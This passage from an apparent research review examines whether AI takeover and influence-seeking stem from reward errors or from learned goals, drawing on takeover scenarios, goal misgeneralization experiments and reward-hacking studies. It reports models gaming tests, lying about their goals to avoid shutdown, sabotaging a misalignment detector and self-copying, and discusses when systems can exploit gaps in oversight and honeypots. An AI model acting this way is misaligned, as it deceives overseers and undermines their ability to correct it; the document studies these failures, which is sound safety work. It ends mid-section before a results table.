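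Christiano stipulates that these systems all generalize "correctly", in the sense that they keep trying to make things look good to a kind of enhanced human judgement, so none of them has a goal unrelated to its training. They take control because doing so protects their score. He does not present this as the most likely future, and placed the story at around the 10th to 20th percentile for how hard alignment is, how competently society responds and how bad the outcome is. Inner alignment is a surprisingly small problem in the story, partly because he wanted to examine outer alignment by itself. He expected some researchers, for example at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to find it very implausible that systems would generalize so neatly.

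The Production Web scenario in Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) has a cruder measure and more competition. Companies adopt AI management software because companies without it fall behind. The automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another, and people receive a flood of cheap goods. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the companies' facilities are too well defended and too necessary to shut down. The companies then use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

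Clarke and Martin classified this story as outer misalignment because the companies maximize production. But Critch calls maximizing production a loose summary, and writes that the companies' true objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters that training shaped to produce good business practice. These networks might contain much that nobody rewarded. Critch is mainly interested in the competitive pressure that pushes events in the same direction whichever company or system takes each step. Christiano disagreed about how much this pressure explains, because he thought that systems that really tried to do what their operators wanted would be enough to avoid the outcome.

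The two stories show that a takeover by systems pursuing a bad measure is coherent. They are weaker evidence that it is likely, since their authors chose the assumptions that make it happen.

### Feedback that sees only behaviour

In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Steven Byrnes makes a more general argument that also applies to measures less crude than profit. RL, or reinforcement learning, is training by reward. Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on a system's outward behaviour and the state of the world. Game scores and the ratings given by a network trained on human judgements are both behaviorist. A curiosity reward is an exception because it depends on whether something is new to the system.

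Overseers can punish only the lies they catch, so in training a penalty for lying is the same as a penalty for getting caught lying. They will miss some violations, and the system will be rewarded for those. Byrnes concludes that such training reinforces "follow the rules" less consistently than "follow the rules unless you can get away with it", so the second motive should win over time.

Some invented numbers help to show when this works. Suppose a violation gains the system 1 if nobody notices and costs it 9 if somebody does. With a probability *p* of detection, the expected reward is

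$$(1 - p) \times 1 - p \times 9 = 1 - 10p$$

This is positive whenever *p* is below 10%. A system that breaks the rules only in those situations will outscore one that never breaks them. Raising the penalty to 99 lowers the threshold to 1% but does not remove it.

The effect of oversight therefore depends on whether the system can recognize situations in which detection is unlikely. An overseer who catches 99% of violations but never looks at one type of file rewards violations involving that type of file, while an overseer who catches only 30%, in a pattern the system can't predict, makes every violation a bad bet. Rohin Shah made a similar point in the comments under Byrnes's post. When Byrnes objected that AI assistants would never monitor a system perfectly, Shah replied that they only need to be good enough that the system can't systematically exploit them, which he thought was still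 a high bar but much lower than perfection.

Byrnes answers that his claim is about what the system wants, regardless of what it can get away with. He compares it to a child who enjoys climbing hills and trees and then says he would like to go to outer space. Stopping the child from going to space is easy, but stopping him from ever enjoying a height would be very hard. Likewise, a system that has benefited from small undetected violations may come to like the idea of a large one. Byrnes's main example is a system secretly copying itself onto the internet, where the copy could gather money and power and help the original with almost anything it was trained to do.

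For the same reason, Byrnes does not expect much from honeypots, which are opportunities to misbehave that developers stage so they can catch and penalize a system. A prisoner punished several times for trying to escape would still leave if the guards were gone and the door was open. Similarly, on this view, a system that falls for a honeypot learns to recognize honeypots. Byrnes recommends using them to check a system, but not as the main way to shape its goals.

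He is also not persuaded that training will settle on honesty because it is the simpler rule. A game-playing system can learn that touching the ghosts in Pac-Man is bad except when they turn blue, so a more capable system could learn that breaking a rule is bad except when nobody will notice.

The first part of the argument concerns outer misalignment, since rewarding an undetected lie is clearly a reward error. The second part concerns inner misalignment. It is a prediction that a system rewarded for small undetected lies will generalize to secretly copying itself onto the internet, which no overseer ever rewarded. If rewarding the small violations made the system seek influence, then the influence-seeking comes mainly from outer misalignment, contrary to the pairing. If almost any training would have led the system to value escape, the faulty reward contributed little.

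Shah also questioned the time horizon. Rewards cover only a limited period, so training should favour sneaky power-seeking only if it increases reward within that period. He thought the periods in use were too short for that, and that Byrnes should have concluded that scheming *might* happen instead of calling these rewards doomed. Another commenter expected the periods to grow to a year or even ten years, because so many valuable tasks take that long. Byrnes replied that his ten-year-old son has a 30-year career plan. He was thinking mainly of a future kind of AI that plans the way people do, and he doesn't expect its plans to be limited to the length of its training episodes. He may be right, but that would move his argument further towards goal misgeneralization.

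Byrnes does not claim that current training has already produced such systems. He points out that the language models he knew got most of their abilities from predicting text, and that training on human ratings was comparatively weak and mostly rewarded short-term results. He was more worried about reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checked answers, which had already produced models that lie and cheat, but he thought even this had probably not led to serious scheming yet. He also didn't count the obvious lies of models like OpenAI's o3 as support for his case, because developers can see them and train them away.

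One reader asked whether the argument proves too much. The reader's concern was that a reward based on a system's internal states, such as a signal that seems to indicate sincerity, would also be imperfect, and the system might learn to fake it. Byrnes partly agreed. He said that the pessimistic argument certainly applies to some rewards of this kind, including curiosity, and that he still had to work out which ones it doesn't apply to.

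### Whether the first story needs power-seeking

If Part I of Christiano's essay can become permanent without influence-seeking, a defender of the pairing could treat these crossed cases as a side issue. Part I would be the dangerous form of outer misalignment, and it would consist of proxy-gaming alone. Clarke's 2020 essay is the most detailed attempt to say what would make it permanent. It lists five mechanisms. The commenter who cited YouTube's recommendation algorithm later went through all five, arguing that none of them would lock in a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI unless the AI sought power:

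| Mechanism | How it keeps the systems in place | The commenter's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term incentives | Companies and governments that give up the systems lose out to those that keep them | Without power-seeking AI, this need not get much worse over centuries |
| Regulatory capture | People who profit from the systems lobby against restrictions | The fault lies with the developers' values |
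| Genuine ambiguity | The measured results look good, so people disagree about whether anything is wrong | Without power-seeking AI, this need not get much worse over centuries |
| Dependency and lost skills | Society can't function without the systems, and people stop learning how to replace them | People may depend on AI and still be able to correct it |
| Opposition | The systems resist correction | This *is* power-seeking |

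Clarke's own view was similar. He expected the first three mechanisms to delay a correction, but his argument that the situation would become permanent relied on dependency and opposition. Shah also thought those two mattered most.

Clarke's historical examples give mixed evidence. He considered the British colonization of New Zealand a fairly close analogy to Part I. Trade initially made the Māori better off, and each tribe needed guns because its rivals were getting them. But the British were seeking control. They used the land they bought to bring in more settlers, and later broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war.

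The agricultural revolution is harder for the commenter to explain. In the account Clarke uses, farming made the average person less healthy for thousands of years, through epidemics, hard labour and a poorer diet. It persisted because farming communities grew larger and displaced the foragers around them, and because farmers could no longer feed themselves any other way. Competition favoured farming societies, which gained power over their neighbours without anyone having to plan it.

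John Wentworth, the alignment researcher who argued under *Clarifying AI X-risk* that human feedback already selects for deception, makes much the same point about AI. Another reader asked him whether deception alone could cause an existential catastrophe, since a model that merely deceives people has no plan to take over the world. Wentworth answered that AI systems will run large parts of the world because letting them is profitable. He said systems that deceive people in ways that gain power, whether or not they intend to, will tend to make more profit, so the economy will select for them. The other reader accepted that, in the wrong social conditions, specification gaming could be the only technical cause of a catastrophe.

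This reply doesn't require a scheming system, but it still involves influence-seeking, because it explains why systems that gain influence would spread. Whether it describes a faulty *training* reward depends on whether market results are used as training feedback, as they are when developers retrain their systems on whatever earned the most money. If unprofitable companies simply go bankrupt, there is no such feedback, and we can learn little about the result from the feedback test.

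Neither side of this dispute supports the pairing much. If Part I becomes permanent because the systems resist efforts to reverse it, their motive can come from the bad measures they optimize. Clarke notes that switching off the systems that keep up people's reported sense of security would lower that number, so systems that optimize it have a reason to resist. If Part I becomes permanent through economic selection, that selection favours systems that gain power. In both cases, influence-seeking follows from rewarding the wrong thing.

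### Influence as one more proxy

A defender of the pairing can still say that all of this is proxy-gaming. A campaign model that lies to win votes is gaming votes as a proxy, and votes happen to be a kind of influence. On this view, "influence-seeking" should refer only to systems that seek influence to serve their own goals, and those still come from inner misalignment.

This is a reasonable description of El and Zou's models, which learned to produce messages that audiences prefer. It fits the trading company less well. The proxy there is profit, and the system takes a loss in the first period to gain control over the market and so raise profit. To count this as only proxy-gaming, the defender has to treat every means to a high score as proxy-gaming, including the seizure of data centres in Christiano's story. But in the standard account, a schemer also seeks influence as a means to some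 other goal. The defender would then be sorting the two systems by where their final goals came from, even though both take the same steps for the same instrumental reason.

This redefinition keeps the pairing true, but only by definition. Originally, a developer who saw a system grabbing resources or disabling oversight had reason to suspect inner misalignment. Now the developer must find out whether the reward caused the behaviour before labelling it, and by then the label adds no information. Christiano's advice to worry about AI killing everyone only because of inner alignment would also no longer be convincing, since some of the lethal cases would count as proxy-gaming.

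The defender is right that the remedy depends on where the motive comes from. If a system buys control only because control raises its profit, then penalizing the purchase, shortening the time horizon or choosing a better measure may remove its reason to buy, but a schemer would still have a reason to seek control under any reward.

Changing the reward only partly tests which kind of system the developer has. A system that keeps acquiring control even though training has consistently penalized it for doing so is probably not doing it for the reward. But a system that stops could be either kind, because a schemer that understands its situation would stop too.

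## Proxy goals learned from a correct reward

In the second crossed case, the reward is correct throughout training, but the system still learns to pursue a proxy. The agent that followed its partner to the wrong spheres is one example. A defender of the pairing can exclude such cases by counting only proxies that people chose as measures. This reply works fairly well against the video-game experiments, which are the clearest demonstrations, but less well against an experiment in which a language model learned to game tests after training on answers that did not game them.

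### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. Collecting the coin gave a reward of 10, and nothing else gave any reward. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still handled the obstacles well, but they usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

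Every reward in training was correct. The trouble is that "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same amount. Suppose a developer moves the coin in a share *p* of the training levels, and an agent that just goes right misses a moved coin with probability *m*. If the two agents are otherwise equally skilled, the one that goes for the coin collects it more often by

$$\text{gap} = p \times m$$

At a reward of 10 per coin, the coin-seeker's advantage is worth 10*pm* per level. When *p* is zero, the advantage is zero whatever *m* is, and more training on those levels does not change that. If *p* is 2% and *m* is, for example, 90%, the coin-seeker collects 18 more coins per 1,000 levels. This difference is tiny, but it always favours the coin-seeker, and training covers many levels.

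Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the misgeneralization, and more randomization reduced it further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough to produce agents that went to the coin wherever it was.

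A gap above zero is not always enough, though. In a second game, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner, the mouse learned to go to that corner. Langosco and colleagues then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, and were surprised that the mouse kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. The formula may explain this. The cheese moved often, so *p* was high, but a mouse heading for the corner would still often run into cheese near it, so *m* was low.

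When the rewards don't distinguish between two goals, the learner's inductive biases determine which one it learns. Langosco and colleagues expect these biases to favour proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that give more frequent feedback. In their CoinRun experiment, the same correct rewards trained two networks towards different wrong targets. To check whether the agent was heading right or heading for the wall at the end of the level, they made the wall permeable. The agent went straight through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, which suggests it was heading right. The training algorithm also used a second network, called a critic, to predict how much reward would follow from a given situation. The critic's predictions were highest when the agent was touching the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference to them.

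### Hoarding keys and shields

In another of the games, the agent earns a reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that grabbed every key it saw did well. In the test levels, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

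Shah and colleagues found something similar in a game on a grid. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it picks up and -1 each time a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, and a monster that runs into a shielded agent destroys both the shield and itself. They trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always around, and then let it play for 200 steps. In the longer episodes it often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps had seen levels without monsters and did not have this problem.

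The agent ate some apples during training and was rewarded for them, while shields never earned a reward, so the information needed to distinguish the two goals was available. Training didn't remove the preference for shields because it worked well enough in short episodes.

Keys and shields are resources, which makes these agents awkward for the pairing. If influence-seeking includes gaining control over resources as an end, an agent that hoards keys it can't use is a toy version of it, and the pairing would predict this from a correct reward. The CoinRun agent's behavior has the same kind of cause, but that agent doesn't pursue resources. The two differ because the reward happened to correlate with a direction in CoinRun and with a resource in the other game.

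### Is "go right" the kind of proxy Christiano meant?

The proxies in Part I are measures, such as the count of reported crimes. Nobody adopted "go right" as a measure of coins.

Langosco and colleagues point out a second difference in a footnote. A system that exploits a misspecified reward scores well on that reward, while a system with a misgeneralized goal scores badly on the reward it was trained with. A developer who still has the CoinRun reward can use it to score the agent on the new levels and see at once that the agent has failed. In Part I, the measures keep looking good while things get worse, which is much of what makes that story frightening.

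The defender has a point, because CoinRun refutes the strict reading of the pairing only if "proxy" covers any feature that correlates with the goal.

But a system could also learn a human measure in the same way. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that writes changes to software. Programmers compare its proposals, judge them well, and click a "merge" button to accept the good ones. The system learns the goal of getting people to click the button. For a long time the best way to do that is to write useful code, so the feedback is right and the system looks excellent. Once it understands its situation, it copies itself onto other computers, steals billions of dollars, and bribes people to click.

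In this story, a model trained with a correct reward first learns to pursue a proxy that people actually use as a measure, then seeks influence to advance it. Shah and colleagues say they don't expect events to unfold as written. The next experiment uses a real model and a more ordinary measure.

### A test-gamer trained on honest answers

Programmers check code with tests, which run the code on sample inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Passing tests is a measure of working code, and a programmer can game it by special-casing, that is, by writing code that detects the tested input and returns the expected result. In 2025, Ariana Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and Alex Turner tried to train a language model to do this without ever rewarding it for doing so. They proceeded as follows:

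1. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. The only way to pass every test was to special-case the wrong one. An added instruction told the model to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing. With this instruction, 28% of its answers were hacks.
2. They sampled ten answers per problem, selected honest ones, and used a second language model to filter out any remaining hacks. They also checked the result by hand and removed two or three hacks that the second model had missed. The final training set had 146 examples.
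3. They deleted the instruction from the examples and trained GPT-4o-mini to reproduce the honest answers, including the reasoning that came before the code, as if nobody had ever encouraged it to hack. They called this re-contextualization.
4. They tested the trained model on fresh problems from the same collection, both with the instruction and without it.

The trained model hacked significantly more often than it had before training. In the most important control, which used the same procedure but left the instruction in place during training, hacking decreased, as one would expect from training on honest answers. The increase therefore depends on the mismatch between the prompt that produced the honest answers and the prompt used in training.

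The increase was nearly as large as the one from ordinary training on a set consisting entirely of hacks. The comparison is less dramatic than it sounds because, as one reader noted, the ordinary training kept the instruction in the examples, so the model could learn to hack when told to rather than to hack unprompted.

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner also had to rule out an effect called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's text even though the text has nothing visibly to do with the trait. This seems to work best between closely related models. They therefore trained other OpenAI models on the answers from GPT-4o-mini:

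| Model trained on the honest answers, without the instruction | Hacking compared with before training | Hacking compared with keeping the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Higher | Higher |
| GPT-4o | Higher | Higher |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Lower | Higher |
| GPT-4.1 | Lower | Higher |

The last column suggests that subliminal learning can't be the whole explanation, although it may have contributed to the particularly strong effect in GPT-4o-mini. The two models whose hacking fell already hacked a great deal before this training. Training on honest answers apparently pushed models both towards hacking and towards honesty, and the push towards honesty was stronger in those two.

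### What the honest answers contained

One objection is that only the last few lines of these examples were honest. In one example, the model had to return the smallest of three numbers, but a test wrongly expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. The model noticed the mistake, considered adding a condition to work around it, and then wrote correct code. The filter kept this answer, so training reinforced the thought of a workaround along with the decision not to use it.

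Half of the reasoning passages mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% identified a test as incorrect. The experimenters also drew ten examples at random and found two clearly suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent.

The filter may even have made matters worse. One reader suggested that reasoning about hacking tends to end in a hack when hacking is easy, so the filter removes it, but ends in honest code when hacking is awkward, so it gets through. The surviving examples would then teach the model to think about hacking where it can't act on the thought. Sampling ten answers per problem usually leaves an honest one to choose even when hacking is easy, which weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

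Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner don't really dispute the objection. They concluded that reinforcing reasoning about hacks increases hacking, even if each piece of reasoning leads to an honest outcome. They were surprised that this effect could outweigh training on outcomes that were all honest. The most informative missing control is training on the code alone, without the reasoning. Several readers asked for it, and one guessed that most of the increase in hacking would disappear.

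How much the experiment counts against the pairing depends partly on whether "correct" feedback has to be based on a system's reasons as well as its answers. If only the code matters, every label was right and the model learned to game a measure that programmers actually use. The defender's reply about CoinRun doesn't work here. This also isn't a textbook case of goal misgeneralization, because the model went wrong on a familiar kind of task, with test problems from the same collection as the training problems.

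The case is still contrived. The measure got into the training data because the experimenters told the model to pursue it, and they wrote that this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack. The experiment shows that test-gaming can arise without wrong labels, but not how often it does.

A developer could in principle use the same mismatch to improve a model's behavior. The developer could generate answers under a strict prompt and train on them under a permissive one, so that the model learns to behave well even when the prompt allows bad behavior. Inoculation prompting also changes the training prompt to influence what a model learns from its answers.

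### Does it happen in reinforcement learning?

The experiment fine-tuned the model on selected outputs, so the model learned to imitate a fixed set of answers. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps producing new answers and the reward penalizes the bad ones. This difference may matter a lot. If hack-minded reasoning led to more hacks, a perfect reward would penalize them, whereas the filter in the fine-tuning experiment only removed them. Reinforcement learning also normally scores an answer under the same prompt that produced it, so the mismatch would have to come from somewhere else.

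No direct replication with reinforcement learning appears to exist as of December 2026. The nearest evidence is in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), in which Khursheed, Morris and Roger trained gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, to follow a written constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations. The last stage was reinforcement learning with rewards from a judge model that checked each answer against the constitution.

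On simple written tasks, such as a thank-you note scored by how many words like "grateful" it contained, the trained models gamed the scoring less often. They still cheated about as often as the original model on Impossible-SWEbench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the task description. The feedback was right about gaming, at least as far as the judge could tell, but its effect did not carry over to programming. However, the feedback only failed to remove a habit the model already had, which is a weaker result than a correct reward creating one.

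By contrast, when Khursheed and colleagues trained the original model in programming environments where a faulty reward reinforced hacking, its hack rate on a similar set of impossible tasks rose from 3% to 38%.

The essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* proposes a more natural route. It distinguishes exploiting a misspecified training reward from "task gaming", which is cheating on a task given in the model's instructions. The essay speculates that leading models may have learned persistence from good rewards, since persistence helps with hard problems, and that this persistence might then generalize to cheating when a problem is too hard to solve. If this is right, it would be a much more important crossed case than the deleted instruction, because developers reward persistence all the time and have good reasons to.

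The essay also mentions an experiment in which training on documents about reward hacking made a model hack more, even though hacking was never rewarded. So someone who finds a model overwriting its tests can't infer that its training rewarded this. Some recommended fixes, such as making the training environments harder to cheat in, would do little if the behavior came from persistence or from documents in the training data.

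### When the reward is itself learned

So far, the system has received the correct reward directly. Training may need millions of scores, and people are too slow to provide them all, so the scorer is usually a reward model, a network trained on a limited number of human comparisons to predict human judgements. Both the reward model and the system it trains are learners, and either can fail to generalize.

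Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, isolated the reward model's part in such failures. They used three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. Each task had a known true reward, which they used to label the better robot movement in each of 52,326 pairs, simulating a person whose judgement is always right.

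A standard formula links the comparisons to the scores. If the reward model gives movements A and B total scores of *r*(A) and *r*(B), it predicts that the judge will prefer B with probability

$$P(B \text{ preferred to } A) = \frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being chosen, and a lead of 2 points raises that to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the judge's choices, but it can do this only for movements that appear in the comparisons. The scores of other movements depend on how the network happens to extrapolate.

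Tien and colleagues then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one:

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success rate, policy trained on learned reward | Success rate, policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards predicted the judge's choices very well, but the robots trained on them performed terribly. In the comparisons for the feeding task, the spoon almost always approached from in front of the face. If distance in front of the mouth is positive and distance behind it is negative, both "a small distance" and "a low number" describe good feeding as long as the spoon stays in front. The reward model learned the second rule, which ranks a spoon 10 centimetres behind the mouth (−10) above one at the mouth (0).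 The policy therefore moved the spoon towards the back of the head.

Poor training of the policy can't explain this, because in all three tasks the learned reward scored the bad policy above the good one. In the reaching task, where the robot folded its arm and spun, spinning scored about 45 and reaching about 3.

So the reward model failed to generalize, and the policy learned to maximize the reward it was given. In CoinRun, by contrast, the reward would have been correct on the new levels, but the policy failed to generalize. The feedback test gives different results for the two networks here, because the reward model received only correct feedback, but the policy received high scores for moving a spoon behind someone's head, which is a reward error. Some researchers would treat the two networks as one system and call this an inner alignment failure. Either way, correct human judgement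 led to proxy-gaming similar to that in Part I, since the score stayed high while the person went unfed.

### How the score can rise while the work gets worse

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives an exact condition for this kind of divergence. It concerns verifiers, which are automatic checkers that accept or reject an answer, but the reasoning also applies to a reward model used to accept or reject answers. Let *a* be the share of all answers that the verifier accepts, and *h* the share of accepted answers that are hacks. The share of correct answers is then *a*(1 − *h*). While the reward is rising, this share falls whenever

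$$a\,\dot{h} > (1 - h)\,\dot{a}$$

where a dot means the rate of change during training. The right-hand side is what the policy gains from having more answers accepted, and the left-hand side is what it loses because more of them are hacks.

For example, suppose the verifier accepts 60% of answers at first, and 10% of those are hacks, so 54% of all answers are correct. Later it accepts 70%, but 30% of those are hacks, so the share of correct answers has fallen to 49%. Since a hack and a correct answer earn the same reward, the training record shows only the rise in reward from 60% to 70%. To detect the fall, a developer needs a separate judgement of which answers were correct.

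### What better labels can repair

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) lists four ways training on human comparisons can fail. People may mislabel a comparison, or they may want something other than the true goal. The reward model may fit the labels badly, or the policy may fail to get a high score even from a good reward model. Better labels directly address the first two.

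Accurate labels make learned reward models more reliable. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tests in which one reward model served as the true reward and others were trained on its preferences. A language model produced several answers to each question, and a learned reward model picked the one it scored highest. Picking from more answers sometimes led to choices with a lower true reward. This happened even when every label was accurate, but noisy labels or fewer labels made it worse. Tien and colleagues also found that noise in the preferences made their reward models' errors worse.

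Beyond that point the remedy is usually different data. Tien and colleagues greatly improved the reaching robot by removing irrelevant inputs, such as the speed of its joints, that the reward model had learned to rely on. *RRM* (2024) reports better reward models and better policies after adding artificial comparisons to the training data. The added comparisons were meant to help the reward model distinguish a good reply to the question from features that score well whatever the question. In the Atari experiments, a policy trained against a frozen reward model did much worse in several games than one whose reward model kept learning from new comparisons of the policy's latest behaviour.

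New comparisons are probably the best general protection for this layered arrangement, but they correct behavior only after it has happened. For example, people can correct the score for a spoon behind the head once a robot has put one there. A more capable system might work out such a plan without trying it first, and if its first attempt does permanent damage, the correction comes too late.

Relabelling doesn't help in CoinRun, because the labels have no errors. Moving the coin in 2% of levels worked because it made the two goals earn different rewards. New situations can help even without rewards. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that continued to learn on levels with the coin elsewhere came to pursue the coin, although it received no reward information on those levels.

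All of this requires the developer to guess which features of the training situations might change. Shah and colleagues doubt that anyone can guess them all. They give the example of an AI assistant that learned to organize Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. It booked restaurants, and she sincerely approved. When she asked for a video call during the pandemic, the assistant pushed for a restaurant instead and told her that vaccinated people can't catch the virus. Reviewing her old approvals would not have helped, because the restaurants had been the right choice at the time.

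## Reward hacking that spreads into sabotage and concealment

Proxy-gaming can also lead to behaviour that looks like influence-seeking. A language model that learns from a faulty reward to cheat on programming tests may go on to lie about its goals or sabotage research in situations the reward never covered. This behaviour would result partly from a reward error, as in outer misalignment, and partly from how the model generalizes, as in inner misalignment. Byrnes predicted something similar when he argued that a system rewarded for small undetected violations may come to like the idea of large ones. Since late 2025 several groups have tested this on real models, with mixed results.

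### From faked tests to sabotage

The main experiment appears in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025. They asked whether reward hacking learned in reinforcement learning causes emergent misalignment, a side effect of narrow training that Jan Betley and colleagues had described earlier that year. Betley's team fine-tuned models to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws, and the models began to give harmful or deceptive answers on subjects unrelated to code.

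*Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026) reports that Anthropic found it very hard to get Claude to discover the hacks unaided. The researchers therefore described the hacks to the model, either in the task instructions or in synthetic documents, such as invented articles and blog posts, that it trained on beforehand. All three hacks produced a passing result without a correct program. One ended the tests early with a success code, one returned an object that counts as equal to any answer, and one changed how the testing software reported failures.

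Researchers then trained the model on coding tasks from Anthropic's production environments, where the hacks worked. It learned to use them and also began to misbehave elsewhere. The Decoder's article on the study, *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, describes how the model responded when someone asked about its goals. In its private reasoning, the model said its goal was to hack Anthropic's servers, noted that admitting this would lead to shutdown, and chose a harmless-sounding lie. When researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting misalignment, it produced a deliberately weak one. It also cooperated with imagined bad actors.

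Nobody had rewarded the model for sabotage or concealment. By the feedback test, the failure counts as a reward error because training rewarded fake solutions, but that error directly explains only the hacking. Calling the whole chain outer misalignment therefore leaves out the spread from hacking to sabotage and concealment, which made it dangerous. But a sound reward would have stopped the chain, since preventing the hacks was one of the remedies that worked, and calling it inner misalignment leaves that out.

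Later safety training was a less reliable remedy. After training on human feedback, the model behaved well in chat but remained misaligned in programming tasks. Yudelson and Ivanov list more diverse training of this kind among the measures that worked.

### Giving permission to cheat

Another remedy, inoculation prompting, leaves the faulty reward in place. It adds an instruction during training that asks for or permits the unwanted behaviour, then removes the instruction when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this on a toy problem by training a model on answers to maths questions that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but answered in English once the instruction was removed.

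Their explanation is that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. The effect depends on the instruction's wording. Saying that the model's code often contains subtle errors prevented emergent misalignment from insecure code, but a very similar instruction that didn't mention errors did not. Wichers and colleagues (2025), who developed the same method in parallel, suggest choosing the instruction that best brings out the unwanted behaviour in the model before training. Both groups trained models on fixed examples, not with rewards.

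MacDiarmid and colleagues applied the method to reinforcement learning by telling the model during training that reward hacking was allowed. The model kept hacking and collecting the reward, but its wider misconduct fell dramatically. When the instructions strictly forbade hacking, the model learned to hack anyway and became far more misaligned than it did with permission.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, replicated the main comparison with Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and described the hacks in the instructions. For a control, they trained the model on a version of the tasks with the loopholes closed. They ran each condition five times:

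| Training condition | Hacks earned reward | Instructions permitted hacks | Wider misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loopholes open | Yes | No | Rose as the model learned to hack |
| Loopholes open, with inoculation | Yes | Yes | About the same as in models that never learned to hack |
| Loopholes closed | No | No | Remained low |

In this experiment, the wider misconduct arose only when hacking was rewarded in a setting where it counted as misbehaviour. The result is hard to fit into the pairing, which assigns each failure a single source. It also means developers may be able to limit the damage from a reward error they haven't found.

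One could object that the inoculation *did* remove the reward error. If the instructions say that the only goal is to pass the tests, a competent and well-meaning system might well choose the hack, so the reward would be correct for the task as stated, even though the developers wanted working code. On this reading, the same reward can be right or wrong depending on the instructions that accompany it. That preserves the claim that a reward error was necessary for the misconduct, but it doesn't explain why a reward for faking tests should produce lies about anything else.

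Anthropic ran into the same ambiguity when it tested its training monitor. The monitor failed to flag one reward hack because an inoculation prompt described that hack as permissible (Anthropic, *Alignment Risk Update*, 2026).

Jose and Stastny also tried to give permission in advance by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then spoke favourably of hacking, even when an opponent argued against it. But after reinforcement learning on the faulty tasks, it was more misaligned than the model trained without the documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other model. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing association between hacking and misalignment instead of breaking it.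 Training a model to say it approves of hacking does not seem to protect it in the way that permission in the instructions does.

### Learning from examples of cheating

The spread doesn't require reinforcement learning. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Mia Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented conversations in which an assistant games the way someone scores its work. The tasks were low-stakes, and many had nothing to do with computers. The models then hacked unfamiliar tasks too, including some that were more realistic and some that called for more blatant cheating. Some of the models also became misaligned in other ways. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) had already found that reward hacking learned on some tasks can spread to others.

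The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) connects this transfer between tasks to goal misgeneralization, because the model keeps pursuing the available signs of success when the exploit changes. That explanation fits the spread from one hack to another well, but is less suited to the spread from hacking to sabotage, because weakening a safety tool doesn't raise any score the model has learned to pursue.

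To explain both, Tan and colleagues suggest that a model picks up malicious intent from its training examples and shifts away from its usual helpful character. In support, they found that adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced emergent misalignment from Taylor's data. The same instruction worked for examples that merely expressed unpopular tastes in art and music, which had also made models somewhat misaligned. Those examples were harmless, so a model can apparently infer a bad character from material that few people would call an error.

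### Replications and a failure to replicate

Outside Anthropic, models have learned to hack much more reliably than they have become broadly misaligned. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, rebuilt the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open-weight models. They kept the three hacks, both ways of giving the models knowledge of them, and the six misalignment tests, but graded the tests more strictly because the original graders had sometimes counted confusion or gibberish as misalignment.

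Two of the tests are close to what Christiano meant by influence-seeking. In one, the model learns that its operators are about to install a system that can detect misalignment, and it has information it could use for blackmail to stop them. In the other, it works as a trading assistant whose role will grow if one more human colleague is caught breaking the rules, and it can fabricate the evidence. These are the shares of misaligned responses:

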